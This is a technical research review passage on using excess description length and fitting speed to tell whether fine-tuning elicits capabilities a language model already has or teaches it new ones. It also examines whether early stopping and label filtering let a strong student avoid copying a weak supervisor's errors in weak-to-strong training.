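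A single example can also provide several bits. Suppose a model is choosing among eight equally likely rules, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain question. The model gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so if the label is "yes", encoding it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. That label eliminates the other seven rules. The model can then answer every later question, so the EDL of this one-example dataset is 3 bits. Donoway and colleagues' explanation of elicitation with very little data rests on this arithmetic.

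Labels this informative are necessarily uncommon. In this example, the label is "no" seven times out of eight and then contributes only 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues state in one proposition that a yes-or-no label contributes at most 1 bit. That limit is correct for the average, but their formula gives 3 bits when the label is "yes".

EDL gives little weight to rare material. If training lowers the loss by Δ on a share π of the questions and doesn't change it on the rest, the average improvement is πΔ. A dataset that taught a model to answer one dangerous question in a hundred, lowering the loss on it by 5 bits, would improve the average by 0.05 bits. An evaluator who cared about that question would have to measure it separately.

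The number of separate things to learn matters too. Donoway and colleagues suppose that a skill consists of *K* concepts, that each example shows one of them at random, and that seeing a concept once lowers the loss on its questions by Δ. For a dataset of *n* examples, they derive

EDL / *n* = (*K*Δ / *n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)]

With 100 concepts, EDL per example rises from 0.09Δ for 20 examples to a peak of 0.30Δ for 179, then falls to 0.19Δ for 500. The rise occurs while each new example still tends to introduce a new concept, and the fall begins once most examples repeat old ones. At the peak, the examples cover about 83% of the concepts.

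This formula suggests that EDL is a poor measure for isolated facts. If each person's birthplace is a separate concept, a training set of 1,000 birthplaces drawn from a million has an EDL of 0.0005Δ per example, even if the model learns all 1,000 perfectly. Fresh questions are nearly always about other people, so what the model has learned rarely helps. A set of birthplaces that the model already knew would also have a low EDL, because the model would have little left to learn beyond the format. EDL would therefore be poor at distinguishing known facts from new ones, the comparison where the gap in fitting speed is largest.

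Learning a format can look like elicitation. EDL per example may drop once the dataset is large enough to teach the format. If the task also requires a skill the model lacks, EDL per example will rise again in larger datasets. An evaluator who tried only small datasets might conclude from the drop that the model already had the skill. Teaching the format beforehand, or scoring only the answer tokens, reduces this risk.

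### What EDL depends on

Like fitting speed, EDL depends on the training settings. Suppose the first-pass losses for the skill the model already has are 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and a lower learning rate changes them to 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. If later epochs still bring the final loss to 0.4, the EDL rises from 3.0 to 8.0 nats, close to the value for the missing skill, although the model and the data are the same. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence reasonable because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information, but they say comparisons should keep the procedure fixed.

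An example's contribution to EDL is its first-pass loss minus the final average loss. This depends partly on the order of the examples, so the largest contributions don't reliably identify the examples the model didn't know. In the dataset for the missing skill, the first label contributes 2.6 nats and the last only 1.2, although the model lacked the skill for both. If they had come in the opposite order, their contributions might have been reversed. Even averaged over many orders, an example's contribution would still mix its difficulty with how much the other examples help.

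Donoway and colleagues treat even the total as an estimate, because another dataset from the same source would give a different value. They recommend reporting this uncertainty. Relative to the dataset's size, this uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples, so 10,000 examples give an estimate ten times as precise as 100 do.

### Experiments with EDL

Donoway and colleagues summarize experiments from a companion paper, apparently *Bits That Count*. The researchers used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter TinyStories model. As datasets grew, EDL per token fell steadily if the models already had the skill and rose at first if they didn't. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, EDL dropped to almost zero.

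In the most convincing experiment, the researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, before measuring EDL on the target task. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers supplied the prior knowledge themselves, this is causal evidence that the pattern in EDL depends on it. Among the studies of fitting speed, only the relearning experiments have comparable control over what the model had learned.

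Donoway and colleagues also found that LoRA began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. For a LoRA adapter with a million trainable parameters, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching. They have no theory that predicts these thresholds, so an evaluator would have to check them again for a new kind of model. *Bits That Count* reports that the patterns hold for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

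Counting trained parameters is another way to judge whether a whole task is new to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovers 95% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that performance rises with the number of parameters along a logistic curve. A task that needed far more parameters might be teaching the model something new, though the paper presents this only as a possible way to distinguish teaching from eliciting abilities the model already has.

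Because EDL is based on loss, it can be positive even when a model's answers haven't improved. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on as few as 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, although their validation loss fell. Other things being equal, a lower loss on fresh solutions raises EDL, so EDL could still be positive for these smaller models. Evaluators should therefore report task accuracy alongside EDL.

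### What each method could establish

A calibrated speed test could give the probability that a model already knew a given fact, for facts similar to the reference set and under the same training settings. If the starting share of known facts were as low as in the medical codes, that probability would usually be too low to conclude that the model knew the fact, but the test could still narrow 1,000 candidates down to 200 for closer study. EDL could support a broader claim, such as that a model needed very little information from a dataset to become good at a task. That claim is more useful to a safety evaluator who wants to know how easily someone could bring out a capability, and it doesn't require deciding whether the model knew each example.

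A claim about a whole dataset can hide exceptions. If 95% of the examples elicit a skill and 5% teach something new, the total EDL may look like elicitation. An evaluator could calculate EDL separately for each topic if each has enough training examples and its own fresh test set. The estimates become less precise as the groups get smaller, and the method does not work with one example per group. Speed and EDL could also suggest different conclusions even if both are measured correctly. For example, a model can take many epochs to fit unrelated facts whose EDL is close to zero.

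No published work validates either method on facts or skills that a frontier model learned in pretraining, and developers rarely disclose enough about that training to check the result. The experiments with controlled prior knowledge used small models, and those for EDL tested skills that the researchers had recently taught. Knowledge that a model picked up in passing from a few documents may behave differently. Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning. Their analysis doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts and has no fixed set of labels to sum over.

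## Does fitting speed separate right labels from wrong ones in weak-to-strong training?

A developer may have to fine-tune a strong model on labels from a weaker model, or from a person who knows less than the strong model does, and some of those labels will be wrong. If the strong model first fits the labels that agree with its own knowledge, the developer could stop training before it copies the errors. Stopping early helps in some experiments of this kind. But the model is reliably slow to fit wrong labels only when the errors follow no pattern, and a weak supervisor's errors often follow one.

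*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studied this setting as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset and used its predictions to label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, hoping to elicit what the student already knew about the task. Their models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, with supervisors as weak as GPT-2 and students as strong as GPT-4.

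They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot responses a person preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

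### The gain from stopping at the right moment

When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. Each example had appeared at most once by then, so repeated training on particular wrong labels can't explain the fall. The student had probably learned regularities in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new questions, which counting the epochs needed to fit each label would not detect.

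To measure how much ideal early stopping could help, Burns and colleagues picked the stopping point at which the student scored best on correct test labels. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 percentage points higher at that point than at the end of training. On reward modeling, it was about 5 points higher. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by chance.

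Burns and colleagues call this stopping method cheating because it uses correct labels, and a developer who had those wouldn't need the weak supervisor. A developer without them can stop when the student agrees most with the supervisor on held-out questions. That seems to gain only about 5 of the 15 points, which isn't surprising, since copying the supervisor's errors also raises agreement.

They got further by changing the training target. Their confidence loss replaces each weak label with a mixture:

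target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own current answer

The weight α rises to as much as 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student can increasingly keep its own answer where it disagrees with the supervisor. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, this cut the benefit of perfect stopping from 15 points to about 5.

A developer may not be able to determine from unlabeled data alone whether the student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that are linear learners, including ones stopped early at a fixed time. They construct two worlds that have identical inputs, weak labels and trained students, and differ only in the correct labels. The student's average squared error is higher than its supervisor's in one world (4.25 versus 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 versus 11.25). No test that uses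 only the weak labels can distinguish the two worlds. A limited number of correct labels is enough to do so, and Li and Cai show that this number depends on how much the weak labels leave unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

### Why networks fit clean labels first

The idea of stopping training before a model learns the errors in its data is older than weak-to-strong training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared image classifiers trained on real data with classifiers trained on noise. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts. With real data, the network classified many images correctly every time, which suggests that simple patterns cover those images. With noise, the images differed much less in difficulty. Networks also took longer to fit all the data when it contained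 noise. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize, which concerns how simple the patterns are rather than whether the labels are correct.

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) randomly flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked the correctly and incorrectly labeled images separately. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabeled images, but it later memorized the wrong labels.

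They also prove that this happens in a simple linear classifier. The two-answer toy model, in which each example pushes the model toward its label with a strength of 1 − *p*, shows why. Suppose 100 examples share a feature that points to the right answer, and 80 of their labels are right and 20 are wrong. If the model starts undecided (*p* = 0.5), the right labels push it toward the right answer with a total strength of 80 × 0.5 = 40, and the wrong labels push it away with a total strength of 20 × 0.5 = 10. The model therefore moves toward the right answer on all 100 examples.

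As the model raises the probability of the right answer, the push from the right labels fades and the push from the wrong ones grows. The two balance when that probability is 0.8, since 80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8 are both 16. At that point the model has fitted all 80 right labels and none of the wrong ones. To fit a wrong label, it has to use something specific to that example, and only that example pushes it to do so.

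This argument requires that most labels are right and that the errors are random, but it doesn't require the model to know anything beforehand. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that prior knowledge isn't needed in a weak-to-strong setting where the student starts from random parameters. The artificial inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both. The supervisor can learn only the easy signals, so it labels inputs that have only hard signals effectively at random. The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds, which the supervisor labels correctly.

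Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student at some point in training has fitted every correct weak label and no wrong one. In a simulation with 20,000 examples and a supervisor that was 85% accurate, the student came close to perfect accuracy on new inputs, then fell back to about the supervisor's level or below as training continued. So a student can fit right labels first even when it has no prior knowledge to elicit. This is another way that using fitting speed as a sign of such knowledge can give a false positive.

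Fitting wrong labels later in training also does not always do harm. In the same simulation with 2,000 examples, the student ended up better than its supervisor even after fitting every error. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes networks trained on 5,600 correctly labeled images of cats and dogs plus 1,400 images of cars with random labels. The larger, deeper networks performed best after memorizing all the random labels, and stopping early brought no visible benefit.

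### When the errors follow a pattern

A supervisor that lacks some skill tends to make the same mistake whenever a question calls for that skill. In the example with 100 labels, suppose the 20 wrong ones all belong to long questions and the other 80 to short questions. The model can fit all 20 errors by learning a single exception for long questions. When the right answer's probability has reached 0.8, each error pushes toward that exception with a strength of 0.8, for a combined strength of 16. A wrong label that the model has to memorize separately has only its own push of 0.8.

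Burns and colleagues came close to testing this by making several sets of weak labels that were as accurate as a real supervisor's but had different kinds of error. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the student overfitted to the errors much faster than it did with a real supervisor's labels. When they flipped labels at random, the student often kept improving throughout training and mostly didn't learn the errors. The result with a real supervisor's labels was in between, as the student improved for a while and then started copying the errors.

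They found the same contrast in a simpler test that trained only a linear classifier on a model's internal features for science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its errors exactly and did hardly any better than the supervisor. When the labels were equally accurate but had random errors, the student did much better.

In the most extreme version, they added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's opinion of the answer, so the student could copy the supervisor without any knowledge of the task. The average PGR dropped from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%, and with the confidence loss it dropped from around 80% to about 5%. The student's knowledge of the subject was the same as before, so its knowledge can't have determined which labels it learned to reproduce.

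More encouragingly, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, which suggests that a smaller model's mistakes are hard to fit for a larger pretrained model. They warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, because models train on enormous amounts of human writing and may be able to predict human mistakes well. Results from image classifiers give this worry some support. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared real annotators' errors with artificial random ones at the same rate, and found that networks memorized the human errors more easily. The paper's explanation is that people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images.

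### Filtering labels one at a time

A developer could keep only the labels that the student fits early, instead of stopping all training at one moment. Methods for noisy labels often select examples by their loss in a similar way. They rely on the small-loss hypothesis, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) states as the idea that examples whose loss stays small are very likely to have correct labels. Liu and colleagues point out that the examples such a filter keeps tend to be easy ones, which teach the model little and may not represent the rest.

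The kind of error matters even more for such a filter. Suppose 80% of the weak labels are right and the student fits 90% of the right ones before a cut-off. The next table uses invented rates for the share of wrong labels it fits before the same cut-off.

| Errors | Wrong labels fitted before the cut-off | Share of kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 97% |
| Partly patterned | 50% | 88% |
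| As easy to learn as the task | 90% | 80% |

In the last row, the filter discards a tenth of the data without any improvement. If the errors were easier to learn than the task, the labels it keeps would be less accurate than the full set.

Several recent weak-to-strong methods filter labels by signals other than fitting speed. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report the most detailed results in *Trust Functions*. They trained a small network to predict whether a supervisor's answer is correct from the supervisor's internal state, using questions with known answers from a different benchmark. They then trained students only on the answers this network scored highest. For multiple-choice questions labeled by a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 98% of the kept labels were right, although the model answered only about 53% of the test questions correctly. The table shows the accuracy of two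 students, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training labels | OLMo 2 13B, supervised by the 1B model | Qwen3 14B, supervised by the 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random selection of weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels with the highest supervisor confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

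The filter helped OLMo 2 a lot and Qwen3 only a little, since unfiltered weak labels already worked nearly as well as correct ones for Qwen3. Selecting by the supervisor's confidence hardly helped either student. Burns and colleagues also found that this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. However, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that stricter filtering by the consistency of the supervisor's answers steadily raised label accuracy.

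The trust score depends on the supervisor's state, so it doesn't reflect what the student knows or how fast it learns. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) addresses prior knowledge more directly by training a model to predict whether the student already knows the answer to a question. If the model predicts that it does, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a weak label. Because this prediction comes before the weak-to-strong training, a developer doesn't have to infer the student's knowledge from fitting times.

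### An experiment that would decide it

To learn what early fitting indicates in weak-to-strong training, researchers would have to record when the student fits each weak label, what it would have answered before training, and whether the label is right. Burns and colleagues tracked agreement between student and supervisor during training, but only as averages over datasets. Oh and colleagues separate right labels from wrong ones, but their student has no prior knowledge, so their analysis can't test how prior knowledge affects fitting.

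The two candidate explanations lead to different predictions. In the next table, "patterns" means regularities in the weak labels themselves, when most of those labels are right.

| Student's answer before training | Weak label | If prior answers set the speed | If patterns set the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Early | Early |
| Right | Wrong | Late | Late for random errors, early for patterned ones |
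| None settled | Right | In between | Early |
| None settled | Wrong | In between | Late for random errors, early for patterned ones |
| Same mistake as the supervisor | Wrong | Early | Late for random errors, early for patterned ones |

Researchers could test whether the student fits right labels sooner than wrong ones, even when it doesn't already know the right answers, by using questions on which it has no settled answer. They could also use questions on which it already shares the supervisor's mistake, to see whether it fits false labels as quickly as true ones. Both kinds of question are probably common in practice, because models trained on similar text can share misconceptions.

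An experiment to test this should give each question a right label in one run and a wrong label in another, so that easy questions can't favor either group. Right and wrong labels should also start at similar probabilities where the student has no settled answer. Researchers should repeat the experiment with random errors, errors tied to a shared feature and a real supervisor's errors, all at the same overall accuracy. They would have to test every label every few updates, since copying can begin within the first epoch. They should also hold out some labels to show when the student starts to predict the supervisor's mistakes on questions it hasn't trained on.

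Fitting speed could serve as a filter for labels if the student fitted right labels sooner than a real supervisor's wrong ones when it initially gave both the same probability. If the difference disappeared once the initial probabilities matched, speed would only measure how well a label agrees with what the student already tends to answer, which a developer can compute before training.
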